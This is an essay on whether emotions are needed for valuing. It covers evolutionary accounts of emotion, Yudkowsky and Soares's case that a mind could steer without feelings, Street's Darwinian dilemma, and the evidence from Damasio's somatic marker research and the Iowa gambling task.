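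At a threshold of 1%, 99 of 100 alarms are false. A hundred flights use 20,000 units, exactly what would be lost in the one attack they avert. An animal that fled only when a predator was more likely than not would avoid nearly all of this wasted running, but it would also sit still through noises that had a 40% chance of being a lion, losing 8,000 units on average each time to save 200. For much the same reason, people put up with smoke detectors that go off when they burn the toast.

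In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse uses more extreme numbers. Panic flight burns 300 kilocalories and an attack does harm equivalent to 300,000, so the threshold for fleeing is a probability of one in 1,000. For noises right at that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 alarms are false. Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his calculations. The proportion is lower for noises more likely to be a threat. When a noise has a 30% chance of being a lion, 70 flights in 100 are unnecessary. The overall share of false alarms therefore depends on how many noises of each kind an animal hears.

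The same reasoning applies to vomiting, coughing, fever and pain, which are minor compared with the dangers they protect against. An animal can respond in these ways without calculating anything, as long as it has a mechanism that triggers at roughly the right point. Selection can adjust that point, just as it made the impala jumpier.

An important limit of the rule is that it treats each decision as if it were the only one. It seems to imply that animals should be quicker to flee where predators are common, since a given noise is then more likely to come from a predator. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, tested this with a model of an animal that has to decide repeatedly. The animal uses one unit of energy at every step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it runs out of energy or forages when a predator is there, and it has to build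 up ten units before it can reproduce.

As Trimmer and colleagues raised the chance of danger at each step from 5% to 20%, the best policy was to require a *stronger* sign of danger before fleeing, because an animal that flees still has to eat later, when the danger will be just as great. If the danger is likely to pass soon, it again makes sense to flee readily. They also cite an experiment in which cichlid fish used to a high level of risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues. Alarms should still be oversensitive when fleeing does the animal little harm, but that harm includes the hunger and danger that come afterwards, so *C* can be much larger than the energy spent on running.

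### Pleasure as a common scale

An animal that is hungry, cold and frightened can't act on all three at once. It must compare needs that have nothing obvious in common. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure and displeasure provide a scale for comparing them.

Cabanac (1991) begins by observing that how pleasant something is depends on whether the body needs it. People who are too cold find moderate warmth pleasant, people who are too hot find it unpleasant, and people at a normal temperature don't feel strongly about either warmth or cold. A flavour that is delicious to a hungry person becomes dull or even unpleasant once they are full. Pleasure is thus a fairly good guide to what the body needs at the moment.

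He also proposes that people add pleasures and displeasures together and choose the option with the highest total. With made-up numbers, an animal might go out into the cold (−3) for a good meal (+5) because the total is positive. If it also smelled a wolf (−10), it would stay where it was.

To test this, Cabanac and a colleague had people in swimsuits and tennis shoes walk on a treadmill in a climate chamber, using 25 combinations of slope (level to 24%) and temperature (5 to 25°C). In each combination, the walkers gave separate ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the exercise were. Adding the two ratings gave a map of how pleasant each combination was overall. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the walkers adjust the other. Walkers on a steep slope chose cold air, and walkers in cold air chose a steep slope. By the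 end of an hour, they had generally settled in the most pleasant areas of the map.

Cabanac got similar results when he had people climb 300 metres on a treadmill. They could trade speed against slope, and their choices followed the sum of the discomfort in their chest and legs. In another experiment, people tasted 25 mixtures of five sweetnesses and five sournesses, and later mixed their own. They chose the mixtures with the highest total ratings, even when this made one of the two tastes less pleasant. That result is less impressive than the others, because he had asked them to choose the mixture they preferred.

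Cabanac also tried the method on a less physical pleasure, playing a video game. According to Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004), people first rated how much they enjoyed the game and, separately, how unpleasant a room became as he cooled it. When they later played in the cooling room, they stopped as soon as their displeasure at the cold outweighed their pleasure in the game. He concluded that pleasure is what allows people to make "any, and I mean any, decision".

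This goes well beyond his evidence, although he did later look at moral choices. In *Pleasure in decision-making situations* (2002), Cabanac, Guillaume and colleagues gave 12 people 50 everyday situations, such as finding a wallet in the street, each with four possible responses. They rated how pleasant each response was to read, then said which one they would choose. They chose the response they had rated highest more often than chance would predict. But people who think they ought to hand in a wallet will probably enjoy reading about doing so because they think it right. Their moral judgement would then explain both the pleasure and the choice, so pleasure need not have determined what they chose.

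*'Pleasures', 'pains' and animal welfare* reports observations which suggest that good and bad feelings vary separately, so a single scale from very bad to very good may be too simple. Scientists have also seriously proposed common scales other than pleasure, including biological fitness, as Spurrett (2014) notes in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*.

Cabanac's treadmill results make it very plausible that people weigh cold against fatigue on some common scale, but they don't show that the *feeling* of pleasure does the weighing. The brain might compare the options unconsciously, with the feeling only reflecting the result.

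### Fitness and happiness

Emotions steer organisms towards what increased reproduction in ancestral conditions, which can differ greatly from what makes them happy. Selection tends to favour health and long life because dead or sick animals have fewer young, but Nesse calls these benefits side effects of selection for passing on genes. He thinks romantic passion and the struggle for status often help people pass on their genes but harm the people themselves. He also notes that in modern societies young men die at three times the rate of young women, which he attributes to selection that favoured competitiveness over caution.

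Anxiety is the clearest example. The smoke-detector calculation includes the energy a false alarm uses, but not how awful it feels. If 99 needless panics don't reduce the number of offspring, selection won't prevent them. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* reports that about 15% of people have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. It also cites evidence that people with unusually little anxiety have lower long-term survival than people with moderate anxiety, partly because they have more fatal accidents as young adults. So being less anxious might make some people enjoy life more but die sooner.

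Modern life probably makes this worse. *Evolutionary psychiatry* suggests that an alarm system set for a dangerous world causes a lot of unnecessary suffering in a much safer one. But most alarms would have been false even on the savannah, so modern life doesn't account for all of the suffering. Some of the suffering is also useful to the sufferer. Nesse points out that people born unable to feel pain die in early adulthood.

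Pleasure can be a poor guide to what to eat. A taste for sugar and fat served people well when both were scarce, but it is just as strong in a supermarket, where acting on it can lead to obesity and illness. A sweet taste also prompts the pancreas to release insulin before any sugar reaches the blood. Nesse explains that if the taste comes from an artificial sweetener instead of sugar, the insulin lowers blood sugar when there is no need.

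A false alarm is thus unpleasant but part of a system that served fitness, whereas the third doughnut is pleasant and may serve nothing.

### Whether there are fixed emotion programs

Constructionists deny that humans have a set of evolved emotion programs. The psychologist and neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best-known constructionist. As Blanchard (2026) explains in a review of her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she is one of many researchers who question the textbook claim that people everywhere make and recognise the same emotional faces. She has also looked for a pattern of brain activity or bodily change that always accompanies a given emotion, and concluded that there isn't one.

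On her view, the brain constructs an emotion by interpreting the body's state using concepts learned from the person's culture. The same pounding heart can become fear on a dark path and excitement at the start of a race. The interpretation affects what the person thinks and does next. If this is right, selection gave people more general abilities from which they learn to construct fear, and Tooby and Cosmides are mistaken to think it built a dedicated program for fearing predators.

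Sznycer and colleagues are replying to another sceptic, Agnes Moors, but much of their paper applies to Barrett too. They mainly argue that evolution should produce universal mechanisms rather than universal behaviour. A good mechanism for handling danger would take account of circumstances, so people would sometimes flee and sometimes fight. Facial expressions should also vary with circumstances. Someone caught doing something disgraceful may gain from looking ashamed, but someone who hears footsteps while still doing it would give themselves away by looking ashamed. They also accept that everyday words are a poor guide to these mechanisms. "Fear" may cover one mechanism for dealing with predators and another for dealing with the possible loss of a friend, so we shouldn't expect a single pattern for fear if it does.

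This reply is reasonable, but if faces, behaviour, feelings and names can all vary, it is harder to say what would count as evidence against an emotion program. Sznycer and colleagues answer that their theories make predictions that other theories don't. They think, for example, that shame evolved to stop people from doing things that would make others value them less. In their experiments, people imagined doing various things, and the shame they expected to feel closely matched how badly other people thought of anyone who did them, even when those other people came from a different culture. Anxiety and sadness did not predict these judgments in the same way. Sznycer and colleagues take this to show that decisions need finer distinctions than good or bad and calm or agitated.

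The result is impressive and hard to explain if shame is only a vague bad feeling, but a constructionist doesn't have to claim that it is. People who have learned a concept of shame would presumably feel more of it about acts that others condemn more strongly, and cultures agree about many of these acts. The kinship index is harder for a constructionist to explain, because the cues affect people who know they aren't related.

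Nesse concedes more in his reply, where he expects emotions to vary between people and cultures, to overlap, and to have parts that don't always occur together, as constructionists emphasise. He denies only that these features count against an evolutionary origin. Mallon and Stich (1999) go further in *The Odd Couple*, arguing that evolutionary psychology and social constructionism about emotions are compatible.

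Barrett doesn't reject evolution either, and called her own approach "Darwinian" in the title of a 2013 article. She disagrees with Tooby and Cosmides about what evolved. Her objection is a serious problem for their detailed description of fear, but a much smaller one for the rest of the steering account. The smoke-detector principle requires only an alarm with an adjustable threshold, and it applies as well to vomiting as to terror. Cabanac's scale depends only on states being more or less pleasant. Barrett accepts that there are such states and regards them as more basic than any particular emotion.

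## From a steering function to the claim that emotions are dispensable

If evolution built emotions to steer animals, it is tempting to conclude that a being with some other way of steering itself would not need them. The argument runs like this:

1. Emotions exist because they steered organisms towards what helped them survive and reproduce.
2. What matters about a steering mechanism is that it steers.
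3. Mechanisms other than emotion can steer.
4. So a being without emotions could have goals and values.

Claim (1) comes from the steering account, and it is plausible even if Barrett is right that there is no dedicated program for fear. The part of (4) about goals is also easy to accept, since even Deep Blue had a goal in the thin sense, but the part about values is disputed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, stated this view in an online exchange about the philosopher David Pearce. As Yudkowsky describes it, Pearce holds that happiness is so compelling that anyone who truly knew what it was like would have to want it. Yudkowsky once thought something similar but gave it up in 2003. He now thinks that when happiness seems desirable in itself, people are mistaking information about their own motivation for a feature of happiness. When they imagine another mind understanding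 happiness, they also imagine it wanting happiness, because their own idea of happiness includes wanting it. But he thinks a mind could fully understand happiness and not care about it.

If Yudkowsky is right, motivation steers behavior and the felt desirability only reflects it, so perhaps the motivation could exist without the feeling. In *Emotions*, McGinn similarly argues that emotions depend on desires. Fear of a looming animal requires a desire to stay safe and a belief that the animal is dangerous, whereas insects and sharks plausibly have desires but no emotions. McGinn describes Spock as having desires, values and an aesthetic sense but no emotions, although elsewhere he suspected that Spock had a rich emotional life. A reader objected that if Spock cares about something, he must be disappointed when it fails. McGinn replied that Spock cares only in the sense that he thinks it would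 be good for things to go a certain way and is disposed to help bring that about.

That is a coherent description of Spock, but a defender of the necessity claim will deny that it describes caring. Yudkowsky's claim about happiness doesn't settle the matter either, because it implies that a mind could be indifferent to happiness, but not that such a mind would value something else.

### Doing the work of curiosity without feeling curious

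*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the most detailed case for (3). They accept that animals probably evolved curiosity because information is often useful in ways that nobody could foresee. But they argue that a mind could investigate things without delighting in discovery, by estimating what the information is worth. For each possible answer, it multiplies the probability of that answer by the benefit of knowing it. It then adds up the results and investigates if the total exceeds the value of the time and resources it would use.

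Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a discoloured patch of ground has a 1 in 500 chance of hiding something worth £2,000, and that digging takes £3 worth of effort. The average return is £4, which is more than the effort is worth, so the mind digs without any sense of wonder.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows such probabilities. People investigate odd things on instinct and occasionally find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom, but digging up discoloured earth only when that takes little effort.

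They treat pain the same way, suggesting that it began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage and later became a general signal not to repeat whatever had just happened. They then imagine a mind that wants 200 strange things, such as an inhuman kind of symmetry and code that uses little memory. It combines these wants into a single score and does whatever it expects to score highest. When a plan fails, it changes its predictions, and therefore its plans, without needing to suffer.

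Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional* discusses the opposing view of the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, who thinks emotions are essential to cognition. If a car breaks down in the desert, Pessoa says, a sense of urgency will lead the driver to look for a quick fix, while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. The post answers that one can appreciate urgency calmly. That seems right, since a machine that treated every hour in the sun as a serious harm would also choose the quick fix.

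A commenter on the post has a better argument for Pessoa's side. If beings could easily change their own motives, they might switch them off, so motives must be beyond their control. Emotions meet this requirement, because nobody can just decide to like seafood. But an example from Yudkowsky and Soares suggests that goals can be stable even in a being that is able to change them. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It may correctly predict that if it rewired itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that there would then be fewer cubes, and it declines because it judges the proposal by the number of cubes.

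McGinn asks why so many animals have emotions if desire and belief can steer an animal well enough. He calls this the Spock Problem, and it is a reason for some caution about (3). But if emotions evolved from earlier emotions, as Nesse emphasises, they may be so common only because evolution had no easy route to an alternative, and an engineer might have one.

### What counts as a replacement

Even if (3) is true, how much it supports (4) depends on what counts as an emotion. By Tooby and Cosmides's definition, which doesn't require feeling, a mechanism that watched for danger, redirected attention and put safety above every other goal might be fear, whatever it was made of. A being with such a mechanism would have a *functional emotion*, an internal state that plays some of the causal roles of an emotion, whether or not the being feels it, so it would not be the emotionless being that (4)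 describes. Another commenter on *Getting Emotional* raises the same worry by asking what a drive is if it isn't an emotion.

To avoid this problem, a defender of the counterargument has to define emotions partly by something other than their function, most naturally by feeling. The mechanism is then a real alternative to emotion. But a follower of James can reply that the mechanism lacks the feeling of fear, which was the only part of fear that made anything matter.

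It is also unclear how many of an emotion's functions a substitute must perform. Boredom stops people from repeating one thing forever when something better may be available. Yudkowsky and Soares think a calculation could do this. In the textbook version of the problem, someone faces a row of levers that give different rewards and doesn't have time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some of them, estimate how much the rewards vary, and then stick with one. They imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake and uses up a galaxy trying every plausible kind. Once further improvements become negligible, it makes the best cheesecake over and over until the end of time.

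Premise (2) assumes that there is a right answer about what the steering is for. The calculation has replaced boredom if boredom's function is to find the best cheesecake, but it has failed completely if that function is to keep a life from shrinking to one activity.

### Whose purpose the steering serves

Yudkowsky's own essays explain why emotions differ from a screwdriver. Somebody using a screwdriver usually wants a screw turned, and any other tool that turns it will do. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on Read the Sequences, he separates several things that people confuse when they talk about a taste bud's purpose. Its cause is a long history of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. Its structure is a sensor connected to circuits that make people want more of what they have just eaten. Its consequence today may be overeating and fewer children. Yudkowsky therefore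 describes organisms as executing adaptations that worked in the past, and denies that they are trying to maximise their fitness.

He makes the same point about anger in Read the Sequences' *Evolutionary Psychology*. Anger exists because angry ancestors had more children, but someone who gets angry after a punch in the nose isn't subconsciously trying to have children. Natural selection is a statistical pattern in who reproduced, and the angry person's brain contains no trace of that pattern's "purpose".

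This is a problem for (2). Steering cannot be what matters to natural selection, because nothing matters to natural selection, and it usually isn't what matters to the organism either. Yudkowsky describes a man who meets a woman in a bar and uses a condom because he wants sex and doesn't want children. Pleasure is much of the point for the man, even though an evolutionary biologist may treat it as a means to reproduction.

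Perhaps organisms had no aims until they had emotions. Emotions would then have given animals their ends, rather than serving ends they already had. If so, it makes no sense to ask what else could serve an animal's ends without emotion, because there would be no ends to serve. This can't be true of goals in the thin sense, since bacteria swim towards sugar and change course when the concentration falls, presumably without any affect. But the steering account doesn't rule out that aims that *matter to their owner* began with affect.

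### Where valuing came from and what it is

Emotions may have evolved because they steered animals, and they may also be what valuing consists of, just as there is more to sweetness than a supply of calories.

Yudkowsky relies on a similar distinction when he defends parental love against cynics. He accepts that selection shaped parents' grief, but thinks parents truly care about their child if their grief is real, unconditional and without ulterior motive. Most parents would be just as devastated by the death of a child who could never have had children. Love is still love even though it has an evolutionary function, but something can serve that function without loving, as an incubator does when it keeps a baby alive.

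Some things are defined by their function, though. A quartz watch has no pendulum, but it tells the time as well as a grandfather clock. If valuing is like telling the time, then a being could replace its emotions with other mechanisms and still value things. The counterargument therefore needs another premise, that to value something *just is* to be steered towards it in the right way. With that premise, (4) follows from (3), provided that the other mechanisms can steer in the right way. The argument then doesn't depend on the evolutionary history in (1).

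"In the right way" has to exclude a lot. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) compares value judgements with the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface and with a Venus flytrap snapping shut on an insect. All three link a circumstance to a useful response, but presumably a flytrap values nothing. Street thinks value judgements differ because a person takes one thing as a *reason* for another, and can step back and question whether it is. A being without emotions might be able to do this too. The best case for (4) therefore rests much more on what such a being could judge and reflect on than on its ability to steer.

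Behaviour alone won't settle whether the being cares. If Anyone Builds It's *Learning to Want* says that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering towards an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. This definition is sensible for predicting what a machine will do, although Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. But because the definition leaves open whether the AI has feelings, it can't show that valuing doesn't require them.

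Suppose a device replaced the emotions of the woman who visits her brother every Sunday, so that she looked after him just as well but could never be upset about him. Some people will think she is still devoted to him, since she would still do anything for him. Others will think she no longer cares about him, even though she visits reliably. The steering account gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

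At most, the counterargument defeats part of the claim that no being could *learn* what to value without emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares show how a mind could learn what is worth pursuing given what it already wants. They suggest that the 200 original wants might come from training, much as human tastes came from evolution. So a being could acquire basic goals without emotions and learn a great deal about how to achieve them. But Svavarsdóttir thinks people use their emotional responses to find out whether their goals are worth having for their own sake, and the counterargument doesn't show that a being without emotions could do this.

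The counterargument gives no reason to deny that emotions are the usual cause of valuing in humans, that they are part of what valuing is, or that they make life worth living. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not mind the last limitation, since they think it would be tragic if a sense of humour disappeared from the future.

### Whether evolution discredits human values

Some people go further and suggest that if humans value their children and their own survival only because ancestors who did so left more descendants, then perhaps these values are unjustified, and a being without them would be missing nothing. Yudkowsky does not draw this conclusion. He still thinks a universe full of happiness is better than one full of paperclips, and denies only that every possible mind would have to agree.

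Street's paper makes the best-known argument about what evolution implies for values. She argues against *realism about value*, the view that some things are good or bad, or that some reasons for action exist, independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes. She starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that kindness should be returned. Creatures that believed the opposite would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that killing other men's infants was sometimes called for, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

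Realists must then explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in, and Street argues that both possible answers fail.

Suppose they say that there is no relation. Forming values under the influence of selection would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. The boat would reach Bermuda only by luck, and most human values would probably be mistaken. Careful reflection wouldn't help much, because people can test value judgements only against other value judgements, which selection has also influenced.

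Realists might instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street replies that there is a better scientific explanation. People who thought they should look after their children tended to look after them and so left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require independent truths about value. It also explains why people are so inclined to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now think is wrong, and why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

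Street rejects realism rather than conclude that human values are unjustified, because she thinks it is far-fetched that most of them are mistaken. In her view, "valuing was (and still is) prior to value", so nothing was valuable before there were creatures that valued things. Breaking a bone is bad because people take it to be bad and that judgement survives scrutiny in light of their other values. People can still be wrong, for example if their contempt for outsiders would not survive such scrutiny.

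Realists have several replies. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that Street's argument would also undermine independent reasons for *belief*, and that this would be absurd. This is unlikely to persuade Street, who thinks her argument probably does extend to reasons for belief.

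The most promising reply explains the match between values and truth without supposing that selection tracked the truth. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If that claim is true, many human values will be roughly right, because selection led animals to enjoy much of what helped them reproduce, and people tend to value what they enjoy. If it is false, many human values are mistaken, and realists should accept this.

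Street objects to using pain in this way. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. It seems odd to insist that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it. But if a sensation counts as pain only when the person is averse to it, its badness depends on an attitude. Realists can answer that they only meant value to be independent of people's beliefs and judgements about value, not of raw liking and disliking. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up some of the independence that Street was attacking. It also leaves realists relying on the claim that pleasure is good, which evolution would have led people to believe whether or not it was true.

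Neither side of this debate shows that a being without emotions could value anything. If Street is right, values depend on evaluative attitudes, but that leaves open what those attitudes consist of. She includes desires, judgements, approval and the pull that a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. On her view, then, an emotionless being could have values if it could have desires or make value judgements of its own. Those who hold that emotions are necessary for values deny that it could do either.

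If her argument is right, such a being would even lose one possible source of values. If there are independent truths about what is good, a being that felt nothing might discover them by reasoning, but otherwise it could discover only what other creatures value. Skarsaune's defence of realism doesn't help much, because it connects people's values to what is good through pleasure and pain, which a being without affect doesn't have.

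## Decision-making after brain damage that blunts feeling

Some people with brain damage seem to feel much less than they used to while remaining as intelligent as ever. Many of them manage their lives very badly, which we wouldn't expect if reason could guide people without help from emotion. The most famous is a man the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot.

### Elliot

Elliot was a dependable man with a family and a successful career in accounting until, at 35, he had surgery for a brain tumour. The operation left damage on both sides of his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he became unreliable and disorganised, lost his job, then started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, a new relationship soon failed,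 and he eventually had to move in with his parents.

Elliot still did at least as well as other people on almost every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. Linquist and Bartol report in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers* that he could also discuss business and complex social issues with above-average understanding. Damasio was most struck by how little emotion Elliot had, which he described as a "general lack of feeling".

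In 1991, Damasio and Jeffrey Saver gave Elliot problems more like the ones he was failing to solve in his own life. When they asked how he would get a friend to watch a different television programme, he suggested changing the channel, using another set, taking turns and, as a last resort, getting rid of the television. He gave significantly more options than healthy people did. He also thought of more consequences when he imagined a bank teller handing him too much money, and he scored above normal on planning how to make friends in a new neighbourhood.

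He could take two hours to get ready for work, and some days he did little except shave and wash his hair. Choosing a restaurant could take hours. He would compare the seating plans, menus and management, drive to each place to see how busy it was, and still not pick one.

Even Elliot could make decisions, although anecdotes like these have encouraged a popular story that people without emotions can't decide anything. He decided to start a business, took several new jobs and began a new relationship, and his trouble was mostly that these decisions turned out badly. He could also give firm opinions. Damasio and Paul Eslinger told him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a castaway who had nightmares after killing his companion for food. Elliot said the psychiatrist was wrong, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge whether they deserve it. In their 1985 paper,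 Damasio and Eslinger wrote that he always answered such questions "without hesitation", but according to the 1991 paper he was reluctant to choose and needed prompting. As Linquist and Bartol point out, these reports conflict, and nobody published any measurement of how long he hesitated.

Other patients with similar damage are often too hasty. In experiments that Schneider and Koenigs review, these patients take more risks than healthy people and are more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. But they can also be slow. When one group had to search for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable solutions.

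### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio thought that Elliot's lack of feeling might explain his bad decisions. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposes that emotional signals from past experience normally help people choose. He calls these signals *somatic markers*, from the Greek word for body. Suppose that a charming business partner once cheated a woman, and that another charming man now offers her a deal. On Damasio's theory, this is roughly what happens:

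1. When the first partner cheated her, she had a strong emotional reaction. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that kind of reaction. It didn't store the facts or the reaction itself.
2. The new offer reminds her of the relevant facts, and she pictures what might happen if she accepts. The stored link also sets off the brain's machinery for emotion, including a structure called the amygdala.
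3. Her body changes, perhaps with a tightening stomach, and her brain registers the change. Damasio calls this the "body loop". Alternatively, her brain goes straight into the state it would be in if her body had changed, which he calls the "as if" loop.
4. This state marks the picture of accepting the offer as bad. If she notices it, she has a bad feeling about the deal. If she doesn't, it can still bias her against the deal.
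5. She quickly rejects the worst options and can then reason carefully about the few that remain.

Damasio thinks the body loop came first in evolution but that people may now use the "as if" loop more often. He thinks emotional markers reduce the amount of reasoning a decision requires but don't replace reasoning. Without them, all the options seem about equally good, so a person has to compare every possible outcome by logic alone, which is slow and can leave out the lessons of experience. Damasio adds that the same defect can produce random and impulsive choices, so the hypothesis can accommodate both the hours spent on restaurants and the reckless business deal. But a theory that fits both extremes should also predict when each will occur, and this one gives little basis for doing so.

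An early experiment gave it some support. Damasio and his colleagues showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. They measured *skin conductance*, which rises briefly when arousal makes people sweat, because sweat helps skin conduct electricity. Healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain reacted to the disturbing pictures. Patients with ventromedial damage did not, although they reacted normally to a loud noise.

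Linquist and Bartol also point out that when the patients had to say aloud what the pictures showed, their skin reacted as much as anybody's. The patients could evidently still have the reaction, but looking at a picture was not enough to trigger it.

### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa wanted a laboratory test that people like Elliot would fail. Antoine Bechara, a member of the group, devised a card game that became known as the Iowa gambling task. Each player borrows $2,000 in play money and has to make as much profit as possible by taking cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though the players don't know this in advance.

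| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250, spread over five cards | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, in rarer and larger penalties | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, in frequent small penalties | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, in rarer and larger penalties | +$250 |

A and B are therefore the bad decks, although they pay twice as much per card. At an average loss of $25 a card, someone who took all 100 cards from them would lose $2,500, more than the loan.

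In the first experiment, the Iowa group in 1994 compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually moved towards C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway through. They finished with a profit. The patients kept choosing mainly from A and B, lost their whole loan and had to borrow more.

In 1996 the group measured skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to show a rise in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and the rise grew as the game went on. They showed no comparable rise before choosing from a good deck. The patients showed no rise before choosing from any deck, though they reacted normally after losing money. Damasio interpreted the healthy players' rise as an early alarm that the patients lacked.

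The 1997 experiment tested whether players reacted physically to the bad decks before they knew which decks were bad. The experimenters interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew and felt about it. On average, healthy players had a hunch about which decks were riskier by about the 50th card and could explain why by about the 80th. But the Iowa group reported that these players had begun to show skin responses to the bad decks, and to avoid them, before they had a hunch. About 30% of the healthy players never managed to explain the game but still chose well. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

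That last finding is the most interesting one for the argument about values because it suggests that a person can know which option is better, and want to win, and still not choose it. However, there were very few patients, and the evidence about healthy players is weaker than it sounds. Fernie and Tunney (2013) point out in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic* that the 1997 difference in skin conductance between good and bad decks was never statistically significant.

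### How much the players knew

People can leave out a lot when answering an open question such as "tell me all you know", because they forget things or keep quiet about what they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore repeated the experiment with two groups of 20 students. One group answered the original questions and gave results much like those from Iowa. The other group had to rate each deck, say which one they would pick if they could use only one from then on, and estimate what each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were.

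From these estimates, Maia and McClelland calculated what each player should expect to make from each deck:

*expected result per card = gain − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty*

For example, someone who thought that deck A paid $100 a card and carried five penalties of about $250 in every ten cards should expect to lose $25 a card (100 − 0.5 × 250), which is the deck's actual average loss.

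Most players could identify one of the best decks every time they were asked, even after only 20 cards. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give estimates that justified the choice. One player's estimates didn't justify her choices, but her comments showed that she understood the game in a less numerical way. Players knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, perhaps because some were still exploring the decks or enjoyed taking risks.

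Damasio had noted that even people with superior memories couldn't keep exact totals for each deck. But a player doesn't need exact totals to see that deck A is costing a lot of money, and Maia and McClelland's results suggest that rough conscious knowledge is enough to explain good play. They don't claim that it actually is the explanation. People may report what they know when asked but choose by some other process.

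They also question what the skin was reacting to. The bad decks were less predictable as well as worse. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks were the less predictable ones, healthy players showed the larger reaction before choosing from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. The Iowa group suggested that the reaction was now a positive marker instead of a negative one. That is possible, but skin conductance rises in both cases, so the player would need something else to distinguish a rise that means "stop" from one that means "go".

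Maia and McClelland suspect that the patients have trouble changing a habit. The bad decks look excellent at first, since one of them pays $100 nine times in a row before a $1,250 loss. In simpler games, patients with this kind of damage learn which choice pays but keep making it after the rules reverse, some even when they can report the change. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked better at first, and patients then did about as well as healthy players. This result is hard to explain if patients need markers to tell good decks from bad.

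The Iowa group (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues) replied in 2005 in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They say the hypothesis is mainly about whether an emotional signal assists a person's thinking, however much the person knows, and was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. They think it predicts the behavior of patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They add that abandoning an old habit takes a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker.

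Their first point is fair, and Maia and McClelland's experiment doesn't refute the hypothesis. But calling the stop signal a somatic marker mostly renames the rival explanation. Showing that the signal is emotional would require evidence other than the same patients failing the same sort of task. Maia and McClelland can also explain why some patients knew the right answer but didn't act on it. The damage might have cut a connection that normally lets conscious knowledge affect both behaviour and skin responses.

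### Measuring knowledge and the body together

Maia and McClelland hadn't measured skin conductance, so a bodily warning could still have come before the knowledge they found. Fernie and Tunney measured both skin conductance and knowledge in 32 people, mostly postgraduate students, who played for real money. Most of them knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and they began to prefer the good decks at around the same time. Their skin conductance before a choice didn't differ significantly between good and bad decks, either before that point or afterwards. So these players learned the game without the early warning that the Iowa group had described.

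One of Fernie and Tunney's results fits Damasio's view better. Before they understood the game, the players who later came to understand it reacted more strongly to penalties from the bad decks. This may have been the first stage in forming a marker. Fernie and Tunney also acknowledge that skin conductance is a crude measure and that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there was none. They cite a 2009 study in which better play was correlated with more knowledge and, separately, with a larger anticipatory reaction to the bad decks. Knowledge and the reaction were not correlated with each other, so each might have contributed independently. But that study's researchers asked about knowledge only at the end, so they couldn't tell which came first.

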